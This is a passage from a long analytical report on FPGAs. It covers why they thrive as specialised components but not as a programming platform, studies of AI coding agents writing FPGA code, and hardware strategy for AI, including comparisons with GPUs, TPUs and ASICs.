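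### Users who never see the FPGA

In all the lasting uses, a well-funded or expert organisation takes care of the circuit, and most people who benefit never deal with it:

| Use | Deadline or data stream | Who designs the circuit | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Response in tens of nanoseconds | The firm's hardware engineers | Traders |
| Network cards | A packet every 60–375 nanoseconds | The cloud company | Cloud customers |
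| Genomics | A long stream of DNA data | A company such as Illumina | Medical researchers |
| Chip emulation | Signals on every tick of the prototype's clock | Chip engineers | Programmers testing software for the new chip |
| Physics triggers | A crossing every 25 nanoseconds | The experiment's engineers | Physicists |

hpc.social attributes the success of FPGAs in science largely to this separation. Biologists can run a genomics program from the command line like any other, and physicists receive data that an FPGA has already filtered. The Stanford group behind *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs* expected this to continue, predicting that developers would do "amazing things" with FPGAs but would have to hide them.

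### Success as a component, failure as a platform

FPGAs are a success as specialised chips. They do jobs that other chips do poorly, and their makers earn billions of dollars a year without needing millions of programmers. It doesn't matter to a physicist who gets the right data that few people know Verilog. *What Happened with FPGA Acceleration?* describes a promising future for FPGAs in specialised uses, especially networking and storage, but expects no "flashy 'CUDA' moment".

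But Intel and Xilinx promised much more than specialised uses, and Amazon offered FPGA acceleration "for all". By that standard, FPGAs have failed, because very little of the work companies have done on them helps other programmers. Microsoft's 30,000 lines of ranking code were useful only to Microsoft. Trading firms come closest to treating FPGA code like ordinary software, since they revise it quickly and often, but they keep it secret. Even when a company sells its work, as Illumina does, hpc.social points out that scientists have to take the product as it is and usually can't modify it.

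The two views are compatible, since a component can sell well for decades without becoming a platform. But the critics are right about organic growth, and F1 is the clearest evidence. It offered independent programmers powerful FPGAs by the hour for more than eight years, but the best-known results were products from specialist companies and a research tool for chip designers. Programming was still hard and builds were still slow, so F1 is not evidence of what would have happened with better tools.

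Hiding the FPGA also makes it easier to replace. Azure's quantum-computing service once let customers run certain optimisation programs on FPGAs, but Microsoft withdrew that option in August 2022. Customers could switch to CPUs by deleting one setting from their code. Azure's network customers might not notice if Microsoft replaced its FPGAs with another chip. CUDA's users can't switch so easily, but a company that wants to replace an FPGA with its own chip may have to convince only one engineering team.

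## Whether AI coding agents remove the programming barrier

Amazon's F1 made FPGAs easy to rent, but they remained hard to program. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code by themselves, could make this easier. In an online discussion of AI-designed chips, a commenter who had worked on hardware verification called circuit design the main bottleneck for FPGAs. The commenter hoped for compilers that would turn a program into a layout of logic gates instead of a list of processor instructions.

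The argument is that FPGAs are rare because few people can design circuits, and that they will spread now that AI agents can. The claim about agents is largely true. The rest is weaker, because programming is only one of the FPGA's problems and agents also help people who use competing chips.

### Agents that tune HLS code

In March 2026, Bhandwaldar and colleagues at IBM tested Anthropic's Claude Code on twelve small programs. The agent had no special training in hardware. One copy split each program into functions, and other copies tried seven versions of every function, with different pragmas or rewritten code. A solver then chose the fastest combinations, by estimated running time, that fit within a limit on chip area. Finally, one to ten agents each took one combination and tried to improve the whole program, for example by merging two loops.

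| Agents in the last stage | Average speed-up over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 7.07 |
| 10 | 6.53 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The average for ten agents is 7.07 in the abstract but 8.27 in the introduction.

The speed-up also depends on the baseline. For six of the programs, the baseline was an automatic search that could use PIPELINE and UNROLL but not ARRAY_PARTITION, the pragma that spreads a list over several block RAMs. The agents made their largest gains on three encryption programs by using ARRAY_PARTITION, which any HLS expert would have tried. For the other six programs, Bhandwaldar and colleagues used human-optimised code as the baseline. The agents did not match it on one of these, a program that analyses images of white blood cells.

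All the running times are estimates from the HLS tool. The team did not place and route the circuits or run them on a board.

*LAAFD*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives agents separate jobs. One translates ordinary C++ into HLS code, and others repair the code if it fails to compile or gives wrong answers. A "judge" then compares the HLS tool's cycle count with the theoretical minimum and suggests changes. In one example, a program adds a number to every element of a 256 × 256 table. The first working version took 65,543 cycles, or about one per element. The judge suggested pipelining the loop and handling four elements at a time. The final version took 16,396 cycles, against a minimum of 65,536 ÷ 4 = 16,384.

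With GPT-5, LAAFD's versions of 15 programs averaged 99.9% of the speed of hand-tuned ones, and the AI fees came to about $50. With the smaller o4-mini, they averaged 52.5%.

For each of seven harder programs, the Los Alamos team ran the agents ten times, and only one or two runs came within 1% of the minimum. The others produced correct but slower circuits. A user can keep the best of ten runs, so the low success rate mostly adds to the cost. LAAFD's circuits can also take up much more of the chip than hand-tuned ones. For one calculation on a 3D grid, LAAFD used 584 block RAMs and the hand-tuned version used 122.

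The cycle counts again come from the HLS tool, not from a board. They also assume a fairly narrow memory connection of 128 bits per clock cycle at 200 MHz, or 3.2 GB per second, for each input or output. The memory on Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5060 supplies 448 GB per second. An agent can therefore match an FPGA expert and still produce a design much slower than a cheap GPU.

### From a written description to a board

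*FPGAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its agents' designs on a real FPGA card, an Alveo U200. The system takes a description of the task in ordinary language and writes several versions of the HLS code. It keeps the best of those that pass the tool's checks and tests the answers by running the code as normal C++. It then writes the host program, builds the bitstream and runs both.

With added tests and repairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that gave the right answers on the card for 72 of 78 tasks (92.3%). When asked only for the code and allowed ten attempts, the same model succeeded on 44.

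Some of the failures would not have appeared in simulation. In one example, the design passed simulation, but the code had unrolled every loop so aggressively that the software could not route it. Other designs gave correct answers in simulation but wrong ones on the card. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, produced ten such mismatches, but only one after Wang and colleagues added examples of known mistakes to its instructions.

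*FPGAgent*'s success rates measure whether a circuit works, not whether it is faster than a CPU or GPU. Producing a correct circuit is an achievement for someone who can't write one, but correctness alone is no reason for that person to buy an FPGA.

*FPGA-GEN* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model on 85 tasks from the same benchmark, generating five solutions to each without repairs. Of the 425 results, 407 (95.8%) passed the benchmark's tests. In earlier work on this benchmark, DeepSeek V3 passed 63.3% with a single attempt. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the need for elaborate repair systems seems to be shrinking. Hu and colleagues expect better models to make parts of their workflow obsolete.

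Hu and colleagues also converted existing C programs and applied a stricter check. The simulated circuit had to agree with the original program on tests the agents had not seen, and it had to fit on the chip. On one set of 107 programs, 104 met both conditions, counting the best result from several runs. They did not route these circuits or run them on a board, so some could still fail in the ways Wang and colleagues found.

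| System | Agents' task | Result | Ran on a board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Factories | Speed up 12 programs | 4.1 to 7.1 times as fast as the baseline, on average | No |
| LAAFD | Convert 15 C++ programs | 99.9% of hand-tuned speed | No |
| FPGAgent | Write 78 programs from descriptions | 72 correct | Yes |
| FPGA-GEN | Convert 107 C programs | 104 agree with the original and fit the chip | No |

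### Whole accelerators written by AI

Most of these tests use short programs, but agents have also built complete accelerators. One of these, FeSens's openTPU, includes the circuit, an instruction set, a simulator, a compiler and a tool for finding slow steps. It runs on an Inspur card with a Kintex-7 chip and two channels of DDR3, an old type of memory. The Japanese article *AIが自分のための推論チップを作るまで* (technews, 2026) reports that the card produces exactly the same tokens as the simulator.

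openTPU works as an overlay, so users can run a new language model on it without building a new bitstream. Anyone with the same card can download the design and extend it. FPGAs have rarely had this combination of quick compilation and public code.

The article's speeds also show what limits openTPU. With 8-bit weights, each weight is one byte, so multiplying the model's size by its speed gives the approximate rate at which the card reads weights:

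| Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Weights read, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 59.0 | 14 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 21.6 | 13 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 6.05 | 16 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.99 | 15 |

The largest of these models is about 16 times the size of the smallest, but the reading rate hardly changes, so memory is probably the bottleneck. Reducing the weights to 4 bits raised the smallest model's speed to 85.8 tokens per second. But an RTX 5060 has roughly 30 times the bandwidth that openTPU uses, and better circuit code can't close a gap that large.

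A separate project with almost the same name suggests that people who are not typical FPGA customers might use agents this way. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *an open hardware tpu on your desk* (2026) describes putting a design based on Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks, on an inexpensive FPGA board. Agents wrote most of the code while a person directed them, and no manufacturer needed to plan the experiment. Organic growth would consist of thousands of projects like this, with people building on each other's work.

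The start-up Architect Labs has built a larger accelerator, Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system designed and verified everything else in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models at 250 MHz on an AMD Versal FPGA, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Architect Labs projects that the same design, made as a fixed chip on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use about half the power. Peddie (2026) points out in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood "remains a prototype and a projection". If the projection is right, agents will have made it easier to design on an FPGA and then replace the FPGA with a fixed chip.

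### The FPGA makers' assistants

FPGA makers are adding AI to their own tools. In October 2026 Altera launched QuartusIQ, an AI assistant for its Quartus software, and AMD has an assistant called Ross. These assistants could be especially useful for dealing with error messages, licences and the many settings that a general-purpose agent may have learned about only from old forum posts.

A week after QuartusIQ, Altera announced Agilex 2X, a new range of chips. Furrier reports that Altera expects the first samples, from the Agilex 27 family, in the second half of 2027. Developers can already compile designs for them with Quartus 26.3 but can't run those designs yet. Altera claims that Agilex 27 will offer 1.8 times the performance per watt of Agilex 7.

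Altera's chief executive, Raghib Hussain, told Furrier that AI would "force a redesign of every equipment out there". If so, manufacturers would need more chips they can change after sale, and more engineers who can program them. Altera's plans fit this prediction, with Agilex 27 meant for data processing and radio, and the other three families for uses such as drones, robots, cars and motor control.

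These are mostly established FPGA markets, where agents could help Altera sell more chips by making customers' engineers more productive. Altera could do so even if programmers did not choose FPGAs over GPUs for general-purpose computing. The four families share software and reusable cores, which should make it easier to move designs between them.

### Build times

Agents don't speed up place and route. In *FPGAgent*, checking a design took tens of minutes, but building the bitstream took three to five hours, so Wang and colleagues allowed only one build per task. At that rate, one machine would need 10 to 16 days to build all 78 designs. Redwood has the same problem. Architect Labs says it can regenerate, recheck and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a specification change, except for full-chip runs, which depend on the speed of the design software.

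FPGA compile times are falling slowly. Altera says that Quartus 25.3 compiles designs in 6% less time than version 25.1, and in 27% less time than Quartus took when Agilex 7 entered production. A 27% reduction would shorten a six-hour build to about 4.4 hours.

Agents make slow builds less of a problem. An agent can start a six-hour build at any hour, so it can complete four a day instead of one. With ten of Amazon's smallest FPGA machines, it could complete 40 a day for about $475. A beginner could describe a circuit on Friday and have a tested version by Monday, without learning by trial and error.

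But agents hardly change the comparison with GPUs, because they can also program a GPU around the clock. If a CUDA build takes 30 seconds, a programmer working one trial after another can make 960 GPU trials for every FPGA trial in a working day, while an agent running for 24 hours can make 720. Both ratios would be lower if they included the time needed to run tests.

### Portability, price and installed base

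Agents may help more with portability. A team could keep a plain C++ version of its program and have agents produce new HLS code whenever a manufacturer replaces its tools, as Intel did repeatedly. LAAFD converted 15 programs for $50, a little over $3 each, although a real product would also need engineers to check the result. None of these studies tested a move between manufacturers, but LAAFD's conversion from ordinary C++ is harder in some ways because the agents start without a hardware design to copy.

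Coding agents don't lower the price of the hardware, so a programmer who gets the code for $3 still has to buy or rent a card. The program's users also need FPGAs, which agents can't supply. Agents could still increase FPGA ownership indirectly, if new designs such as openTPU became useful enough that people bought cards to run them. GPUs developed in the opposite order, with the hardware coming before the programs.

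The scarcity of circuit designers is therefore a real barrier, and the *FPGAgent* results suggest that agents can remove much of it for small tasks. Other barriers remain, and they now matter more. Someone who couldn't write Verilog in 2022 might not have got far enough to worry about build times or memory bandwidth, but with an agent, the same person could get there in a few days.

### The same agents on GPUs and custom chips

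A programmer with an agent will choose an FPGA only if it does the job better or more cheaply than the alternatives. Agents also write GPU code, probably better than they write FPGA code, because they have more examples to learn from. The Los Alamos team noted that GitHub has little FPGA code.

GPU code still has room to improve. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had made one GPU routine for language models up to 32.5% faster. A gain of that size would cancel the 10% lead that AMD's V80 FPGA card had over the A100 GPU in the tests described earlier.

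Agents can also move CUDA code to rival GPUs. AMD's HIP language closely resembles CUDA, and AMD has long offered tools that translate most of the code automatically. In January 2026, a Reddit user reported using Claude Code to port the CUDA part of a program to AMD's ROCm in about half an hour. This is one person's account, and a working conversion may still need tuning, but it suggests that agents could make it much easier to leave Nvidia.

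That could open the market to FPGAs as well, but other fixed chips are better placed to benefit because they don't need a new circuit for each program. Google's TPU is already gaining customers, and *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them. The paper also found that Google's latest TPU gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one large language model. It attributes the TPU's progress in software to Google's work with the developers of PyTorch and other widely used software, not to coding agents.

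Agents are making custom chips easier to design too. AlphaEvolve suggested a simplification to the Verilog code for a circuit in one of Google's TPUs. OpenAI used AI much more extensively for its Jalapeño chip. *重新设计推理芯片*, zartbot's Chinese-language analysis of the chip, says that AI led the design of the hardware and software and that OpenAI had a physical chip within nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño improves on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in throughput and efficiency.

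### How cheaper programming could still favour FPGAs

FPGAs could gain even if agents cut the cost of programming FPGAs and GPUs by the same percentage. Suppose a company can pay engineers $200,000 to write an FPGA design or $20,000 to write a GPU program. The hardware costs the same, and the FPGA would save $50,000 in electricity over its life.

| | FPGA programming | GPU programming | FPGA's electricity saving | Cheaper choice |
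|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | $200,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | GPU, by $130,000 |
| Agents cut programming costs by 90% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 | FPGA, by $32,000 |

The FPGA still costs ten times as much to program as the GPU, but the difference has shrunk from $180,000 to $18,000, which is less than the electricity saving. Agents could therefore make FPGAs worthwhile for many jobs that were once too small to justify hiring a hardware engineer. This is the strongest argument for FPGAs, and it holds even if agents are no better at circuits than at GPU code.

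It depends on the FPGA already having an advantage, such as lower power use or a faster response. That advantage is often small or absent for large language models in data centres. For products that sell in large numbers, the same reasoning favours ASICs, since agents reduce their design costs too. FPGAs might therefore take some small, specialised jobs from GPUs and lose some high-volume ones to ASICs.

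### Results that would show an improvement

None of the four studies of agents compared an FPGA with a GPU, so they can't show whether FPGAs are gaining on GPUs. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks and budget on an FPGA card and a GPU of similar price. The budget would cover AI fees, build machines and software licences. The researchers would run the finished programs on real hardware and measure speed, response time and the energy used by the whole computer.

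They would then repeat the test with a newer agent. For each task, they could calculate

relative position = FPGA performance per dollar ÷ GPU performance per dollar

If this ratio rose from one generation of agents to the next, agents would be helping FPGAs more than GPUs. It would stay the same if FPGA and GPU programs both became twice as fast for the same budget. For FPGAs to win new users, the ratio would also have to pass 1 on tasks that many people care about, not only on the trading and networking jobs where FPGAs already do well.

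Adoption would need a separate measure, because a good benchmark result may not lead anyone to buy a card. The most convincing sign would be a growing number of public FPGA projects by people without hardware training, which other people run and extend on their own boards. openTPU and the Harvard experiment are early examples. They would be stronger evidence if other people were still building on them in a few years, after the original cards had gone out of production.

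## What the FPGA record implies for AI hardware strategy

Laboratories, companies and governments have to choose AI hardware now, before anyone knows whether agents will bring FPGAs more users. The usual reason for betting on reconfigurable hardware is that nobody can predict what AI models will look like in five years, so a chip that can change its circuits seems safer than one that can't. The bet rests on four premises:

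1. AI methods change faster than companies can redesign chips.
2. Reconfigurable chips can follow those changes.
3. The gain from following them exceeds the cost in silicon.
4. Someone can write each new design in time.

Cloud network cards meet all four conditions. The rules for handling packets change often, a new bitstream can implement those changes, GPUs process packets poorly, and cloud companies employ engineers who can design the circuits. AI models fit the conditions less clearly.

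### How fast AI methods and chips change

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. New number formats for AI arrived in 2022 and again in 2023, so formats have changed faster than chips can be developed. The main calculation has changed much less. AlexNet spent most of its time multiplying matrices in 2012, and so do today's language models, nearly all of which use a version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A chip that multiplies matrices quickly has therefore stayed useful throughout this period.

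New fixed chips also come out more often than they did in 2020. According to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Google released four new TPU systems in a single year. Several teams can work in parallel, so each chip can take longer than three months to design, but customers wait less for one that supports a new method.

智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that Amazon used AI agents to run hundreds of power-saving experiments at once on Trainium4, its next AI chip. The agents finished months of work in under a week and made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient. In a year, Amazon raised its target for the chip from 6 to 10 times the computing performance of Trainium3, and from 4 to 5 times the memory bandwidth. But Trainium4 is not due until the second half of 2027, and an FPGA owner could load a new circuit well before then.

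The second premise holds within limits. FPGAs can be reconfigured to support a number format that didn't exist when they were made, as the MXFP4 case proved. But reconfiguration can't add memory, so it doesn't help with growth in model size, which has been much of the change in AI. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,490 GB in MXFP4, and just storing them would require 47 of AMD's V80 cards.

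### Whether flexibility repays its cost

A simple calculation shows how much change the third premise requires. Suppose an FPGA and a GPU cost the same and last five years, and the FPGA does 0.4 times as much work as the GPU on today's models, close to the average in the *Cruella* tests. After three years, a new method appears that the GPU can't run at all, while the FPGA runs it at its usual speed. By then the GPU has done 3 GPU-years of work, but the FPGA will do only 5 × 0.4 = 2 over its full five years. The FPGA comes out ahead only if the GPU becomes useless within two years. In practice, a GPU can nearly always run a new method in some form, even if slowly.

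The cost of electricity doesn't change the result much. In the earlier example, the FPGA draws 60 watts and the GPU draws 282. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the FPGA would save about $970 over five years of constant use, or about a fifth of the price of a U55C, but the GPU would do two and a half times as much work.

Urías Jiménez (2025), in *Beyond the GPU*, takes the opposite view and calls FPGAs "intrinsically superior in energy efficiency". One of his two examples is a camera system that looks for faults in railway tracks. It checks 60 images a second on an FPGA, with 1.39 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. For equipment on a train, that may be reason enough to choose an FPGA. But he accepts that GPUs are generally the better choice for training and for large models, where most of the money goes.

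The fourth premise was false for most of the FPGA's history, and other chips had the same problem. Thompson and Spanuth cite Cell, a processor from IBM, Sony and Toshiba that reached the public in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The companies ended the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. Coding agents have made this premise much more plausible. The weakest part of the case for FPGAs in AI is now the amount of silicon they need.

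### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main argument is another reason to want flexible chips. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is the capsule network, a neural network meant to better track how an object's parts fit together. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers had less reason to pursue it.

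Chips have since become more specialised. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by computer architects, describes them as exceptionally good at matrix multiplication and the few operations that go with it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could favour transformers over text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. That example is not very convincing, because a diffusion model works on many tokens at once, as in prefill, which suits a GPU. In 2025 the start-up Inception Labs reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from a diffusion model on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

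Hooker argues that software as well as hardware decides the lottery, and she notes that even simple algorithms are painful to write for an FPGA. By her argument, FPGAs should therefore lose the lottery too, although they would be a way out of it if only hardware mattered, because a researcher can build whatever circuit an idea needs. So far they have lost, and no leading AI method began on an FPGA. *SymbolicLight V2*, the model designed to skip most of its weights, is the kind of idea that an FPGA lets a researcher try, but it performed worse than a conventional model.

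The theory is hard to test, because a good idea that failed for lack of hardware looks the same as a bad one. Agents could make such tests more common, because a researcher can now use them to build a small circuit for an unusual algorithm without a hardware team. The circuit can show whether the algorithm benefits from custom hardware even if it doesn't beat a GPU.

### The splitting of computing into specialised chips

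Thompson and Spanuth argued in 2018 that computing was splitting between ordinary processors and specialised chips. Specialised chips had seldom been worth designing, because ordinary processors improved so quickly that they soon caught up. That changed when progress slowed, from a 48% annual rise in performance per dollar in 2000–2004 to only 8% in 2008–2013.

Their model compares two ways to spend the same money over T years, either on one specialised chip or on a series of improving ordinary processors. If the ordinary processors improve by a fraction g each year, the two choices are equally good when

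speed-up of the specialised chip = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

T is longer when fewer chips share the design cost, because each one is then more expensive. With a design cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip and a new processor every four years,

T = 2 × (1 + 30,000,000 ÷ (50 × number of chips))

For 81,000 chips, T is about 16.8 years. At 8% a year, the first formula then gives a speed-up of about 2, so a chip that is twice as fast just breaks even. The table shows how the slowdown lowered the number of chips needed:

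| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

FPGAs ought to do well in the gaps that this table leaves. A hospital or observatory that needs 500 chips can't justify a $30 million design, but it can use an FPGA and avoid that cost. The risk for FPGA makers under this model is that they need a larger initial speed advantage when rival chips improve faster. Over four years of use, a specialised chip has to start about 1.2 times as fast as a rival that improves by 8% a year, and 2.4 times as fast as one that improves by 48%. In AI the rival is the GPU, whose memory bandwidth rose fourfold in about four years between the A100 and the B200.

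Later events support the main prediction. The share of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers that use accelerators rose from 29.2% in June 2020 to 53% in June 2025, according to *LUTstructions*, and the largest cloud companies now design their own AI chips. FPGAs gained little from this change because most users too small for a custom chip chose GPUs.

A model written in PyTorch can run on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, usually with some adjustment, so the split between processors has also affected programmers less than Thompson and Spanuth expected. They predicted that applications would end up on different processors with different software.

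### Buying GPUs or building ASICs

Buying GPUs avoids nearly every barrier that FPGAs face. The software already exists, builds are quick, and new employees probably know the tools. But the buyer pays Nvidia's prices and may have to wait. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a worldwide shortage of high-end GPUs that raises costs and delays projects.

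A company with enough work can design an ASIC instead. Suppose a chip programme costs $300 million a year, including compilers and libraries, and saves 30% of what the company would have spent on GPUs. The programme breaks even at a GPU bill of $1 billion a year. With a bill of $20 billion, the company saves a net $5.7 billion a year, and with a bill of $100 million it loses $270 million.

Google's TPU is the oldest large example. Vahdat, a senior vice president at Google, says it now has nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Demand from AI companies has grown quickly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that roughly $400 billion of the computing commitments in Anthropic's stock-market filing involve TPUs.

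Amazon started later, and The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* calls it a laggard in AI chips. Its chip business is still large, and Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, reports that annual revenue is more than doubling, although the total also includes Amazon's ordinary processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the summer that the company might sell its Trainium AI chips to other data centres. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), who follow the chip industry, once nicknamed Trainium3 "the Amazon Basics TPU", but in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* they now see "impressive momentum".

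In December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a chip for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon designed the chip and a language model called Ergo together, and Ergo generates 2,200 tokens a second on it, according to 智东西. A company that controls both the model and the chip can adjust the model to suit fixed circuits, so it has less need for reconfigurable ones.

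### Why the TPU did not need organic growth

The TPU met none of the four conditions that helped CUDA. Nobody had one at home, and outsiders couldn't try one at first and had no existing code to reuse. It succeeded because Google, its owner, was also its main customer.

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data-centre capacity, as Thompson and Spanuth recount. Experts put the cost of designing the first TPU at tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of doubling its data centres. Before designing the chip, Google knew that the demand existed and which programs the chip had to run, and its own engineers could adapt those programs. Nvidia didn't know what people would use CUDA for, so it had to attract thousands of outside programmers.

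Google was its own customer for the TPU, so it could keep improving the chip for years before outside sales mattered. Intel had no such protection for its neural-network processor, which it was working on with Facebook. Thompson and Spanuth listed that processor among the promising new chips in 2018, but Intel dropped the line in 2020.

Microsoft was the main customer for its own FPGA system too, and this kept Catapult and its successors going for more than a decade. But Microsoft's FPGAs never became a platform for outside programmers, because Brainwave's customers could use only the circuits that Microsoft had prepared. The TPU eventually did become one, since Google's compiler accepts new models from customers. Google has also offered researchers free TPU time since 2017.

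Outside buyers of TPUs depend on Google, which competes with many of them. Ghoshal reports that Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or for rental, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, puts Google's own AI development first.

### Chips that are reconfigurable in larger units

Some companies have looked for a compromise between FPGAs and fixed chips in coarse-grained reconfigurable arrays, which have ready-made arithmetic units and memories. Routing a 32-bit number on an FPGA means setting switches for 32 separate wires, while one setting in an array can steer all 32 bits together. The array therefore needs far fewer switches and settings, and its compiler has far fewer pieces to place and connect. But the designer can't build an arbitrary circuit on it. If the units don't support a 4-bit format, for example, the array has to convert the numbers first, as a GPU does.

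SambaNova, which Stanford researchers helped to found, sells arrays of this kind for AI. Its SN40L chip has 520 MB of on-chip memory and 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory. SambaNova's software compiles models from PyTorch, but many customers just send requests to models the company already runs. NextSilicon, an Israeli company, aims its Maverick-2 chip at scientific computing. Its compiler accepts ordinary C, C++ and Fortran, finds the parts of a program that run most often, and lays those out on the chip. It can change the layout while the program runs. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has built a test supercomputer with 128 of these chips.

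Both companies avoid HDLs and hours-long builds, and they get software by accepting code already written for other machines. That is a much better starting point than Intel's FPGA tools had. But neither company has an installed base outside its own customers, and each has to fund its compiler from modest sales.

The idea also has a long history of disappointment. *LUTstructions* reviews academic designs from the 1990s and 2000s, including PipeRench, whose compiler adapted ordinary C programs. Interest faded as conventional processors became better at finding operations to run in parallel. The newer companies must also compete with GPUs, so they need a clear advantage on some class of programs. Irregular scientific calculations, which leave much of a GPU idle, are a more promising target than matrix multiplication.

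### FPGAs beside GPUs

FPGAs can also support GPUs by doing jobs such as moving data between machines. Large models run on many GPUs, which must constantly combine their results. *FpgaHub* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this communication occupies 20 of a GPU's 132 processor clusters. Moving that work to another chip would free the GPU to do up to 18% more arithmetic (132 ÷ 112 = 1.18), if arithmetic is what limits its speed.

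In Wang and colleagues' design, the FPGA sits on the network card and writes incoming data straight into the GPU's memory, bypassing the CPU. The GPU can start a transfer by writing a single value to the FPGA. They report that the FPGA handles network messages in about 2 microseconds, while the CPU takes at least 10. The FPGA can also fetch data from storage drives and prepare it on the way to the GPU.

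This strategy leaves the heavy calculation to GPUs. *FpgaHub* itself puts GPUs at about ten times the computing power of FPGAs from the same generation. The strategy also needs no installed base, because a cloud company can write the circuit once and let GPU programmers call it from a library. Its weakness is that fixed network chips, such as Amazon's Nitro, can do much of the same work, and data-centre companies can buy programmable network processors from Nvidia and AMD. FPGAs keep an advantage while communication methods are still changing, but may lose it once those methods settle.

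### A small reconfigurable region inside a CPU

A more distant possibility is to give every processor a small area of lookup tables for custom instructions. A program that repeatedly shuffles bits in an unusual way could load a circuit for that operation and then use it like a built-in instruction such as addition. Loading a circuit has to be very fast, since a processor may switch between programs thousands of times a second. Two earlier research systems needed 0.3 and 0.9 milliseconds to load an instruction through the standard ports of commercial FPGAs.

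*LUTstructions* gets this down to 32 clock cycles. It stores the circuits in ordinary memory alongside the program and keeps recently used ones in a cache, as processors do with instructions. The region has no registers and data passes through it in only one direction, so every custom instruction takes the same short time, 5 cycles in the prototype. One of the slowest standard vector instructions on current processors takes up to 23 cycles.

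Buyers would get the reconfigurable region with the processor, so it could reach a large installed base, as gaming cards did. Each circuit would be tiny, which should make it quick to build and easy for an agent to write. A programmer could fall back on normal instructions on machines without the region. But the prototype is itself a circuit loaded into an FPGA, and no major processor maker has announced anything similar. If Intel and AMD chose different layouts for their regions, the portability problem would return. A region this small would also not help with large AI models.

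### Which strategy suits whom

| Strategy | Barriers it avoids | Source of software | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy GPUs | Nearly all | CUDA and its users | High prices and dependence on Nvidia |
| Build ASICs | Slow builds for users, cost of programmable wiring | The owner's engineers, then PyTorch | Too little demand to cover the design cost |
| Coarser reconfigurable chips | HDLs, hours of place and route | Compilers for existing code | A small company may not last |
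| FPGAs beside GPUs | Need for an installed base | One expert team | Replacement by fixed network chips |
| Reconfigurable region in a CPU | Price, access, slow reconfiguration | Compilers and small shared circuits | No commercial product |

A laboratory that develops new models should generally buy or rent GPUs, or TPUs if it is large enough to get a good price, and keep its code in a framework that runs on both. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting software for a new processor costs about $11 a line, or roughly $1 million for 100,000 lines. Coding agents lower that cost, so starting on one chip and moving later is becoming less risky. An FPGA makes sense for a laboratory whose hardware must respond faster than a GPU can, such as in an experiment that has to react within microseconds.

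Cloud companies have the strongest reason to build ASICs, because they know how much computing they and their customers use. They can use FPGAs in their networks until the requirements stop changing. A chip start-up can use an FPGA to find customers before paying for an ASIC, as Positron did, though it should expect to spend much of its money on the compiler.

A government that wants an alternative to Nvidia would probably do more good by funding shared tools, such as open compilers and a standard connection between circuits and their memory, than by subsidising FPGA cards. Amazon's F1 showed that access alone attracts few programmers. Funding tools would still be a bet on specialised uses. Testing the same agents on FPGAs and GPUs, as described earlier, would cost little by comparison and should come first.

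### Export controls and chip tracking

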